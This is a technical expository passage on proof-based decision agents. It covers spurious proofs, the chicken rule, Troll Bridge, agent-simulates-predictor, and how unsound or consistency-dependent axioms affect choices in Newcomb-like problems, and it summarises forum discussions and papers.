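Slepnev's malicious supplier Q succeeded because it chose which proof the agent saw. In the comments on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, another forum member asked whether a world program could do the same to an agent that searches for proofs itself, in order of length, and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Slepnev said he didn't know.

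A commenter called gRR tried several constructions. In one, the world itself searches up to a very large length for a proof of the sentence that favours the bad action. If it finds one, it pays 5 for the bad action and 0 for anything else. The sentence is therefore true whenever it has a short enough proof, so it is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent finds the proof. But gRR then noticed that the proof exists whichever agent faces this world, so the supposedly bad action always pays more than the alternatives and the agent is right to choose it. Slepnev found gaps in other versions, and the thread ended without a working example.

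Garrabrant proposed a related conjecture that if P → Q has a much shorter proof than P → ¬Q, then Q is what would happen if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample in which the world pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof in PA, of at most n characters, that A()=1 → U()=10. Otherwise it takes action 2.

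Since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA has a short proof that it pays 0:

1. Suppose that A()=1. Then the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves A()=1. It therefore proves U()=10.
3. The world pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent. The world therefore pays 0.

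PA can carry out this whole argument, and the length of the proof grows only in proportion to log n. PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, because a trace of the agent's failed search shows that A()≠1, which implies any payoff for action 1. But every proof of this has more than n characters, since the agent would have acted on a shorter one. So for large n, the implication with the unwanted payoff has a much shorter proof, and the agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

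The gap between log n and n is exponential, and Slepnev's check up to 10ᴸ may no longer be enough at that scale. The example shows that a short proof can lead to the wrong payoff even with the standard axioms of PA and no malicious supplier. It doesn't show that Slepnev's agent fails, because the agent in the example searches for only one sentence. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repaired conjecture based on a measure of distance between sentences, but according to a note later added at the top of the paper, this version fails too.

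## What happens when the axioms are inconsistent, false or under suspicion

The guarantees for the best-outcome-first agent and the agent with the chicken rule assume that the agent's theory is sound. Neither agent can confirm this, because a consistent theory cannot prove even its own consistency. Whoever chooses the axioms may choose unsound ones.

### Inconsistent axioms

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an oracle answers "yes" to whatever the agent asks first, and the agent's code then determines what the agent does.

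| Agent | Proof it acts on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box-seeking agent | Two-boxing pays more | Both boxes |
| Its mirror image | One-boxing pays more | One box |
| Best-outcome-first agent | The first action in its order yields the highest payoff on the list | The first action in its order |
| Agent with the chicken rule | It does not take the first action it checks | The first action it checks |
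| Benson-Tilsen's agent with fixed payoff lists | Each action yields the first payoff on its list | The action whose list starts higher, or the one that wins ties |

These choices do not depend on what the boxes contain, so swapping the payoffs of the two actions would not change what any agent in the table does. A chicken-rule agent that checks one-boxing first gets the million only by luck.

The first two agents would make the same choices with true axioms. The two-box-seeking agent takes both boxes with any theory to which Löb's theorem applies, and its mirror image always finds the genuine implications.

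A program with a limit on proof length may never find the contradiction in its axioms. Suppose Slepnev's 2010 agent takes both boxes because it found a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. A trace of its run proves that it takes both boxes, and the text of U() then gives a payoff of $1,000. This contradicts the billion-dollar payoff, and the proof of the contradiction is not much longer than the trace. So if every proof of a contradiction is much longer than a trace of the agent's run, the agent does receive the payoff it acts on.

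### Consistent theories with a false axiom

Let F be the consistent but unsound theory from earlier, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". F proves its own inconsistency, because any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in F.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gave F as an example of a bizarre theory. Elsewhere in the thread, readers worked out how the chicken rule works with any consistent theory that proves itself inconsistent. Suppose the agent uses F and checks one-boxing first.

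1. F proves that F is inconsistent, and therefore that F proves every sentence, including A()≠1.
2. By the agent's code, a proof of A()≠1 makes the agent take one box at its first check. So F proves A()=1, and hence A()≠2.
3. Since F is consistent and proves A()=1, it does not prove A()≠1. The first check finds nothing.
4. The second check looks for a proof of A()≠2, which exists by step 2. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

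If the agent checks two-boxing first, the same steps make it take one box. With an inconsistent theory the agent takes the action it checks first, and with F it takes the action it checks second. The commenter who wrote out the proof assumed only two actions and did not know how to handle more. The steps above work for any number, because F refutes every action except the first one checked.

The chicken rule therefore requires more than consistency but less than soundness. With two actions, the agent triggers its rule only if its theory proves its own inconsistency, which restates the condition that the commenters found. Some false axioms are harmless. For example, if the theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA would become inconsistent if we added the axiom that PA is consistent", it does not prove its own inconsistency, so the agent still takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

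The best-outcome-first agent fails with F in much the same way. Soares and Fallenstein do not consider such theories, but the derivation is short. Suppose the list of payoffs starts at 1,001,000 and one-boxing comes first in the order of actions.

1. F proves that F proves everything, so it proves that the agent's first query, A()=1 → U()=1,001,000, succeeds. From the code, F then proves A()=1.
2. With the text of U(), F also proves U()=1,000,000. If it proved the sentence in the first query as well, it would prove two values for U(). F is consistent, so the first query actually fails.
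3. The second query is A()=2 → U()=1,001,000. F proves A()≠2, so this query succeeds, and the agent takes both boxes.

Again, the agent takes one box if two-boxing comes first in the order. If the list starts at 1,000,000, it takes one box in either order, because F proves the genuine implication that one-boxing yields the top payoff. If two-boxing comes first, F proves A()=2 and U()=1,000, so it cannot prove the top payoff for two-boxing.

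Soares and Fallenstein write that their guarantee follows from the consistency of PA. They argue that if PA refuted an action, the agent would return either that action or another one that PA proves to lead to the best outcome, and that returning the refuted action "would be a contradiction". This is right if the agent returns the refuted action at its first query, because the theory can verify a "yes" and would therefore prove that the agent takes the action. But to prove that the agent returns an action at its second query, the theory must also prove that the first query fails, and F proves that it succeeds. An agent that uses F can therefore take a refuted action even though F is consistent. Their conclusion holds for PA, because PA is sound, but it doesn't extend to every consistent theory.

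A designer is unlikely to adopt the axiom "PA is inconsistent". A false axiom about the payoffs is a more ordinary mistake, and it does more damage. Suppose the designer adds to PA the axiom that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. The text of U() implies that two-boxing pays $1,000, so the theory proves that the agent doesn't two-box. The chicken rule then makes the agent take both boxes.

This happens whichever action the agent checks first. If it checks two-boxing first, it finds the refutation and takes both boxes immediately. If it checks one-boxing first, that check fails. Had that check succeeded, PA could verify this and prove A()=1, making the new axiom's "if" clause provably false. The axiom would then follow from PA alone, so adding it could not make the theory inconsistent. But the theory would prove both A()=1 and A()≠1. After the failed check, the agent goes on to refute two-boxing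 and take both boxes. The best-outcome-first agent also takes both boxes in either order, for similar reasons.

Given the text of U(), the axiom about the billion dollars is equivalent to A()=1, which means that the agent takes one box. Adding A()=1 itself as an axiom therefore also makes the agent take both boxes. The axiom is then false, although A()=1 is true of the agent that uses PA alone.

The results below are for the agent with the chicken rule in Newcomb's problem. They also hold for the best-outcome-first agent if its list starts at 1,001,000 and "checked first" refers to its order of actions.

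| Theory | One-boxing checked first | Two-boxing checked first |
|---|---|---|
| PA | One box | One box |
| An inconsistent theory | One box | Both boxes |
| PA and "PA is inconsistent" | Both boxes | One box |
| PA and "two-boxing pays a billion dollars" | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If an agent has no oracle, its axioms need only be consistent. Slepnev's 2010 agent and the finite versions of the chicken rule always halt, so a trace of the run proves what the agent did. If such an agent took a refuted action or acted on a false payoff, its theory would contain a contradiction. The agent therefore takes one box even if its theory is F, provided that its limits are long enough for the genuine proofs. F proves that a contradiction exists somewhere, but a finite check, which can be carried out in PA, shows that no proof within the agent's limit contains one. Agents with an oracle need more than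 consistency because no finite calculation can verify a "no" from the oracle.

The axiom about the billion dollars is still unsafe for an agent without an oracle. If Slepnev's agent has that axiom, the agent finds it immediately and takes both boxes. A trace of the run then shows that the theory is inconsistent, but the trace is far longer than any proof the agent examined.

### True axioms and a payoff that depends on consistency

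An agent that uses PA has only true axioms. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, and a world program can make a payoff depend on whether PA is consistent.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10. When the search has a length limit, PA proves both that action 1 yields 10 and that it yields 0. When the agent has an oracle, the earlier argument from Gödel's second theorem still proves that action 1 yields 0, but there is no proof that it yields 10. In the theory F, the agent's search succeeds, so F proves that the agent takes action 1 and receives 0. F contains every theorem of PA, so a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10 would make F inconsistent. The agent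 therefore finds no such proof, takes action 2 and receives 5.

This agent searches for a single sentence, so one might blame its narrow search. But agents that compare the payoffs of both actions can fail too, as a small change to Newcomb's problem shows:

```
U():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1,000 if A() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
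```

PA is consistent, so the new condition doesn't change what any program receives. The program "return 1" gets $1,000,000, and "return 2" gets $1,000. PA still proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, but it can no longer derive from the text of U() that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

Suppose that the agent uses PA and the chicken rule, and checks one-boxing first. Let C be the sentence A()=1 → U()=0.

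1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent takes one box.
2. The agent did not take one box by comparing payoffs. If neither check had found a refutation, PA would prove only $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and the agent would have taken both boxes.
3. The second check can lead only to two-boxing. So the agent took one box because of its first check, which means that PA proves A()≠1.
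4. PA can verify that the first check succeeds, so it also proves A()=1. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The opaque box is then empty, and U()=0. So if C is provable, C is true.
6. PA can follow steps 1 to 5, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.
7. PA is sound, so neither check finds a refutation. The agent compares $0 with $1,000, takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

The agent gives up $999,000 without proving what it will do, even though every axiom is true and the chicken rule is in place. PA doesn't refute one-boxing, and the proof that one-boxing yields $0 is not spurious in the sense of relying on such a refutation.

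Now suppose the agent checks two-boxing first. If PA were inconsistent, that check would succeed and the agent would take both boxes. So if the agent takes one box, PA is consistent and the opaque box is full. PA can carry out this argument without Löb's theorem. It therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and the agent takes one box.

The best-outcome-first agent's choice here also depends on the order of its actions. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first query would succeed and it would take the first action. With one-boxing first, PA proves C by a similar use of Löb's theorem, and the agent takes both boxes. With two-boxing first, PA proves the million and the agent takes one box.

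Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom solves this particular problem, because the agent then derives the million from the text of U() and takes one box whichever action it checks first. But the world program could test the consistency of the stronger theory instead, and the agent would again take both boxes if it checked one-boxing first.

A different condition for putting the million in the opaque box defeats the agent in either order. Suppose the box contains the million if the agent takes one box, unless PA proves that the agent does not take one box. PA is sound, so any agent that takes one box finds the million. Let D be the sentence "if A()=1, then PA proves A()≠1", which amounts to "one-boxing yields $0".

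Suppose D is provable and the agent with the chicken rule takes one box. As before, it can't have chosen by comparing payoffs, because $0 is less than $1,000. It must have found a refutation of one-boxing, so PA proves A()≠1, and D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D. If the agent took one box, D would imply that PA had proved a falsehood, so the agent takes both boxes. This argument requires only that PA refute one-boxing, whereas the argument for C required PA to be inconsistent, so it doesn't matter which action the agent checks first.

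### Troll Bridge

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Demski's *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, the agent's theory is PA, and its reason counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent. Crossing is worth −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 otherwise, and the stream is worth 0. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

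Crossing the bridge corresponds to one-boxing in the variant of Newcomb's problem that depends on PA's consistency, and taking the stream corresponds to two-boxing. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off the bridge by default. PA proves by Löb's theorem that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses. The agent therefore takes the stream, although the bridge would have held.

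Readers found two gaps in the proof as Demski wrote it. The first is in the step that infers an inconsistency in PA from proofs of two different payoffs for crossing. Those proofs show only that PA proves the agent doesn't cross. A commenter filled this gap. If PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, it also proves that crossing yields 10, and it proves from the agent's code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.

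The second gap is that Demski applies Löb's theorem under the temporary assumption that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole implication "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", as in the argument for C above, closes this gap.

Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default, so the result depends on a detail of the agent's code. The order of the agent's checks has a similar effect in Newcomb's problem. Demski replies that it is worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depends on its default action. He also suggests that the argument would work again if the troll also blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default, although he had not checked the proof in detail.

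In the simplest version, Demski accepts the agent's decision. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot know that its theory is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe, and the stream is a reasonable choice. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be uncertain. The agent also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. The same defence applies to two-boxing in the variant of Newcomb's problem, since an agent that accepts only proofs might well settle for $1,000 if it has no proof that it would get the million.

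A version with probabilities removes this defence. The agent assigns probability zero to anything its theory refutes and probability one to anything its theory proves. If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action immediately, which is the probabilistic form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and does not cross the bridge if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

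Suppose that the theory proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent's expected payoff for crossing is then −10, so it could cross only through the rule for probability zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, the theory therefore does prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent never crosses. Demski notes that the agent would still not cross if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, because it is certain of the bad outcome and never weighs the risk.

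The mistake is just as large in a version of Newcomb's problem where the opaque box is empty if the agent takes one box because it assigned probability zero to one-boxing. Otherwise, a one-boxer finds the million in it. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the agent assigns more than a one-in-a-thousand chance to the box being full. But the theory proves that a one-boxer finds it empty, so the agent takes both boxes.

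Some readers thought that an agent with more realistic doubts about logic would cross, since it might be 99% confident that crossing is safe without having proved anything. Demski replied that even this agent becomes certain of the conclusion once it sees the Löbian argument. A reader objected that an agent with limited powers might never find the argument, and that Löb's theorem may not apply when "provable in PA" is replaced by "provable by this agent". Demski answered that Critch's bounded version of the theorem can be used instead, under some further assumptions. He also claims, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to sentences before they are proved or disproved, could cross safely for a long time and then stop once it found the argument.

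These results leave the chicken rule in what Demski calls a "catch-22". An agent without the rule is open to spurious proofs, but an agent with it can be misled by arguments like the one in Troll Bridge. He does not recommend giving up the rule, because spurious proofs are much more common.

### A defective agent or an unfair problem

The commenter Gurkenglas defended the agent by restating its reasoning. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up, and therefore it should not cross. Another commenter accepted this reasoning for an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is still deciding.

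Demski answered Gurkenglas with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she should avoid the move. She has judged the move by what it would imply about her skill, before working out its consequences.

Gurkenglas replied that this can be sensible if the player has grounds to doubt her skill. Demski conceded the point and narrowed his claim to say that it is a mistake to expect poor play after a move when that expectation is the only reason for calling the move poor. He allowed that the agent that acts on proofs might be closer to the sensible case, since it would never knowingly take a risk. He regards the probabilistic agent's reasoning as plainly circular, because that agent could cross as a calculated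 risk.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a similar objection to its own example. The proof infers from the agent's action that the search succeeded. The post calls this step "causally backwards" because the search causes the action. The inference is valid, but the post argues that it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

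Defenders of proof-based agents have replied that the agent can reasonably treat the consistency of PA as something its action controls. On that view, the agent reasons correctly and the problem is unfair. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against such agents depends almost entirely on whether this idea of control is unreasonable.

Slepnev calls a problem fair if only the agent's action affects the payoff, and this definition helps to separate the cases. The problem is fair in this sense when the million requires PA to be consistent, because PA's consistency is a fixed fact independent of the agent. An agent that checks two-boxing first gets the million, and so does the program "return 1". The agent that fails differs from the first of these only in the order of its two checks, so it is hard to blame its failure on the problem.

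The defence is stronger for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the box is empty if PA proves that the agent does not one-box. The payoff then depends on what PA proves about the agent's code, so the problem is unfair by Slepnev's standard. A problem is also unfair by that standard if a troll punishes the agent for crossing by default or because of the agent's rule for probability zero. But in the Newcomb version, the program "return 1" still gets the million.

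In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes two tests for a genuine case of Troll Bridge. The agent must fail whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be some sense in which it could succeed by simply taking the action. He contrasts this with a troll that punishes a trial-and-error learner for every crossing it makes without a record of earlier safe crossings. The learner can never build up that record, so it cannot succeed, and its refusal to cross is not a sign of bad reasoning.

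By these tests, the probabilistic version of Newcomb's problem is a genuine case. The agent takes both boxes however likely it would otherwise have thought the million to be, and an agent that took one box for any reason except the rule for probability zero would find the opaque box full. Demski notes that an agent that trusts proofs less might avoid this, but he finds this unsatisfying because better reasoning would then make its decisions worse. He would prefer an agent that accepts every proof and can still expect a good result from crossing, even when it supposes that its theory has proved the opposite. That would block the Löbian argument, so the bad proof would never arise. He had not yet constructed such an agent.

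## When the proof the agent needs does not exist

In the basic problem, both lines of U() call A(), so T can prove that the prediction matches the choice. Suppose instead that the predictor runs another program, B(), and the opaque box holds the million if B()=1. B() returns the same value as A(), but T cannot prove this or rule out any of the four combinations of prediction and choice. As far as T can prove, one-boxing could pay $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing could pay $1,001,000 or $1,000. T therefore proves no sentence of the form A()=a → U()=u, and the agent takes its default action.

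Published designs differ on what happens next.

| Agent | When it finds no proof | Payoff here |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box-seeking agent | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Best-outcome-first agent (Soares and Fallenstein) | Takes the first action on its list | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Best-outcome-first agent in the ZFC and PA cases below | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| Agent with the chicken rule | Stops without choosing | None |
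| Slepnev's 2012 agent without a fixed length limit | Keeps searching forever | None |

The third agent takes both boxes without a spurious proof or a false axiom. Its default has a rationale, the causal theorist's argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing for each value of B(). T can prove this, and two-boxing would be correct if B() did not depend on the agent. Whoever writes the default has to guess how the prediction depends on the choice, which the proof search was meant to establish.

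### An agent that can work out the prediction

T might instead prove what B() returns without proving that it matches A(). If T proves B()=1, it proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If T proves B()=2, the proven payoffs are $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so the agent takes both boxes whatever its default is.

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem based on this possibility, known as "agent simulates predictor". Slepnev published it with a formal model in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), where Drescher commented that he had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma discussed by Wei Dai and others. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to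 simulate the predictor completely. Once it has computed the prediction, it no longer treats the prediction as depending on its choice, so it prefers to take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty. Drescher observed that the agent would be better off with a decision theory that takes one box here, if the predictor can tell that it does.

In Slepnev's model, the agent generates all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The predictor generates proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but it assumes, as an extra axiom, that the agent's theory is consistent.

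1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains some amount X.
2. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose that it takes one box anyway. Then it must have found another proof, according to which one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
4. Since the agent does take one box, its theory would prove two different values for U() and would be inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out.
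5. So the agent takes both boxes.

A short proof is enough because the predictor never needs to know X. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

One commenter thought that the problem contradicts itself, because the reasoning about the predictor assumes that the prediction is accurate, while the reasoning about the agent assumes that it is fixed. Slepnev answered that the predictor is right, since it predicts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. A better objection was that Slepnev had not specified what the predictor does if it finds no proof. He said that it should then leave the opaque box empty.

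Another commenter suggested a predictor that looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the opaque box exactly when it finds one, as FairBot does with cooperation. Slepnev expected his agent to still take both boxes, and thought that to one-box, it would also have to look for proofs in only one direction. For example, if the predictor and the agent search the same theory without a length limit, and the agent one-boxes exactly when it proves that the opaque box is full, then the argument for two copies of FairBot applies. The box is full and the agent takes only that box. But this agent would also leave $1,000 behind if the opaque box were full regardless of its choice.

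### The two cases with ZFC and PA

Slepnev's model gives the agent more computing power and the predictor stronger axioms. Two later cases separate these advantages. One side searches for proofs of at most N characters in ZFC, which proves that PA is sound, while the other searches for proofs of any length in PA.

Let Ω() be the predictor's program, which returns 1 if it predicts one-boxing and 2 otherwise. The opaque box contains the million if Ω()=1. The predictor searches for a proof of A()=1 or of A()=2, stops at the first one, and returns that answer. If neither proof exists, it returns 2. The agent is best-outcome-first and takes both boxes by default.

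Both cases use the same lemma. Let R() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that R() halts within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that R()=1 exactly when PA proves R()=1. "Short" here means about log N characters. There are two directions to prove:

- If PA proves R()=1, then R()=1, because PA is sound and ZFC proves that it is.
- If R()=1, the run of R() is finite, so PA can trace it to the end and prove R()=1.

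The ZFC proof only has to show that the trace exists, not write it out. A search through all proofs of at most N characters may take a number of steps exponential in N, but stating that bound takes only about log N characters. A commenter noted that the trace grows faster than the number of steps, because each line has to record the whole contents of the machine's memory. This does not affect the argument, because the part that uses PA has no length limit.

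In the first case the agent uses ZFC up to the limit and the predictor uses PA.

1. The agent's search is bounded, so the lemma applies to A(). ZFC has a short proof that A()=1 exactly when PA proves A()=1.
2. ZFC also proves that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove both A()=1 and A()=2. It follows that Ω()=1 exactly when A()=1. ZFC therefore has short proofs of both genuine implications.
3. The queries about $1,001,000 fail for the same reason as in the basic problem, and so does any query about whether two-boxing pays $1,000,000. Because the agent's search is bounded, this requires only that ZFC be consistent.
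4. If N is large enough, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.
5. PA can trace this finite run, so the predictor finds a proof of A()=1 and fills the box. The agent receives $1,000,000.

In the second case the theories are swapped. The predictor uses ZFC up to the limit, and the agent has an oracle for PA.

1. The predictor's search is now the bounded one, so the lemma applies to Ω(). ZFC has a short proof that PA proves whichever value Ω() returns.
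2. Suppose Ω()=1. Then PA proves that the box is full, and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It does not prove the same of one-boxing, because the agent would then take one box and receive only $1,000,000, which would make PA unsound. So the agent takes both boxes.
3. Suppose Ω()=2. Then PA proves that the box is empty, and so that two-boxing pays $1,000. A proof of any sentence earlier in the search would again lead the agent to act on it and receive a different amount. So the agent takes both boxes.
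4. ZFC can carry out steps 1 to 3 in a short proof. If N is large enough, the predictor finds a proof of A()=2 and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

In the second case, PA does not prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it did, the agent would act on the proof and receive nothing. PA does prove that one-boxing pays $0, and this proof is not spurious, because it comes from tracing the predictor's run and PA does not refute one-boxing. The chicken rule would therefore make no difference. The agent would find no refutation of either action, compare $0 with $1,000, and take both boxes.

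*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, obtains the same two results without length limits. It replaces PA with PA+Π₁, which adds as an axiom every true sentence stating that all numbers have some property that a finite calculation can check for each number. "PA is consistent" is one such sentence, since it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. The added axioms settle every question that a halting oracle can answer, so searching for proofs in PA+Π₁ requires an oracle one level more powerful. ZFC still proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, and the lemma holds for any sentence built from the new axioms with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that uses ZFC takes one box against a predictor that uses PA+Π₁, but takes both if the theories are swapped.

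### Too much knowledge or too little trust

Drescher's description suggests that the agent fails because it knows too much: it can compute the prediction, and then treats the contents of the box as settled. A comment on the second case suggests instead that the agent trusts the predictor too little, because the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The same is true in Slepnev's model. One could argue that an agent without that trust is right to take both boxes.

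The comment then explained why the result is still worrying. The agent's theory proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. We would expect the agent to prove neither statement if it merely lacked information about the predictor, and both if its reasoning were spurious. Instead it proves only the first, and the box is empty because the agent acts on that proof.

Greater trust would not help an agent that can still compute the prediction. Suppose the agent has an oracle for any sound theory at least as strong as PA, and the predictor searches for proofs in a sound theory up to a fixed length. The agent's theory can prove how that search turns out, so steps 2 and 3 of the second case still hold, and the agent takes both boxes. Since A()=1 is then false, the predictor cannot prove it, and the box is empty. If the agent's theory is strong enough, the predictor may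 find no proof of what the agent does and leave the box empty by default, but the payoff is still $1,000.

If ZFC, the predictor's theory, is consistent, then the sentence "ZFC is consistent" is an axiom of PA+Π₁. The agent that uses PA+Π₁ takes both boxes even with this axiom.

Nor is trust always necessary. Let the predictor search PA without a limit and fill the box exactly when it proves A()=1, and let the agent search PA up to N characters. PA has a short proof that if A()=1, a trace of the run proves it, so the box is full. The agent therefore finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, although PA cannot prove its own consistency. Since PA is sound, no better payoff comes first, and the agent takes one box. It cannot compute the prediction within its limit, because that would mean tracing its own run. (The predictor in the first case above stops at a proof of either action, so the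 agent there does need to exclude an earlier, false proof of two-boxing.)

These examples favour the view that the agent knows too much, or at least that it uses its knowledge badly. One commenter wrote that the agent may have the knowledge as long as it does not use it for this particular decision. It is harder to say how a program should tell which knowledge to ignore. Several people have made suggestions:

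- Nesov tried to apply his diagonal step to the predictor. The agent first makes sure that no short proof settles the prediction outright. It then acts early, on a proof of how the prediction depends on its choice, before it has used enough steps to simulate the predictor. An early decision may also be within the predictor's reach.
- A commenter proposed letting a proof use its own length as a premise. The agent and the predictor could both prove that any overlong proof leads to $1,000 or less, and the agent would then choose a shorter proof that leads to the million. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically, but that his formalisation did not.
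- Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent choose a policy from an early stage of its beliefs, before it has worked out the things that its policy should not take into account. The difficulty is the timing. Very early beliefs are chaotic, and late ones may already include the prediction. In a comment, Richard Ngo asked whether one could begin from a still earlier stage and build on that.

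A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* says that information should never harm a rational agent, unless another agent makes itself worse off to punish it for having learned something. An updateless agent is supposed to avoid the harm by responding to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Drescher's predictor leaves the box empty because the agent will take both boxes, not because the agent learned something, so an agent that computed the prediction and provably ignored it could still get the million. Slepnev's agent is based on updateless decision theory, but it does not ignore the prediction, because it compares all the payoffs it can prove, including those that follow from the prediction.

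The difficulty does not arise in the same way when the predictor simulates the chooser. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses that case for a predictor that is nearly always right. It treats the chooser as uncertain whether it is the real participant or the simulated one. If it is simulated, its choice produces the prediction. Drescher's predictor does not simulate the agent, so the agent cannot reason this way.

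### A predictor with a time limit

In 2012 Slepnev studied a simpler related problem, which he called the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes it will two-box if it has not finished by then, so the agent has to find the proof it needs within those N steps.

An agent with the chicken rule and an oracle takes only a few steps, because the oracle answers at once. The predictor runs the same code, including the calls to the oracle, for up to N steps. If N is larger than a provable bound on the number of steps the agent takes, the agent's theory proves that the prediction is correct, and the agent takes one box.

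Without an oracle, success depends on how hard N is to describe. Suppose N is large and random, meaning that no program much shorter than its digits can produce it. The predictor's source code has to contain N, so it is more than log N characters long. Any proof about the world program has to include that code, so it is at least as long. An exhaustive search for such a proof takes time exponential in the proof's length, which is more than N steps. The predictor gives up first and leaves the box empty. The genuine proof does exist in this case, but by the time the agent could find it, one-boxing would earn nothing.

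If N has a short definition, such as a tower of exponentials, the agent may be able to one-box. Slepnev's version searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A()=a and A() halts within a certain time, then U()=u", where the time limit is a function g(L) of the proof's length L. This agent one-boxes successfully whenever N is larger than g(L) for the genuine proof. Since g grows doubly exponentially, this covers predictors whose code defines N with three exponentials or something more compact.

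The agent here chooses its running time as well as its action, and makes both "if" clauses true by what it does. Slepnev thought that a program could control other facts about itself in the same way, such as how much memory it uses. A commenter doubted that the sentences had to mention the running time, since the search already had a limit, but later accepted that the version without the running time has no obvious short proof.

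### Whether the problem is fair

Some readers blame the problem for the agent's failure. One commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage, because the agent cannot have the corresponding axiom about the predictor. To see why it cannot, suppose that two theories S and T each prove the other consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could verify the contradiction, and since T also proves S consistent, T would be inconsistent too. S can prove this implication. S also proves that T is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.

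Another commenter called the problem ill-posed. On this view, a decision theory takes a description of a world and produces a strategy, and the world may respond only to the strategy. A predictor that examines the decision theory itself breaks that rule.

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2019), Chris Leong accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. In Drescher's problem the agent's algorithm also matters, because the predictor may mispredict an algorithm that is too complex for it. Leong accepted that unfair problems occur in life, but asked whether this one belongs to a class of problems in which one algorithm should achieve the best result every time.

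One respondent saw no reason to define a class of problems that excludes this one, since it captures something about real bargaining, as in the game where a human writes 9 because the agent will adapt. (The respondent also claimed to have devised that game, and could not find it in the work by Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein cite.) Leong suspected that an algorithm that did well on such problems would do badly on others. The respondent answered that if one decision theory handles these problems and another handles the rest, a third could identify the kind of problem and apply the right theory. This assumes that the agent can identify the problem without first working out the prediction.

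Another respondent had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem does not translate into any of them. The respondent agreed that the problem seems unfair in spirit, but had found no satisfactory class of fair problems for programs without oracles, and called this an open question.

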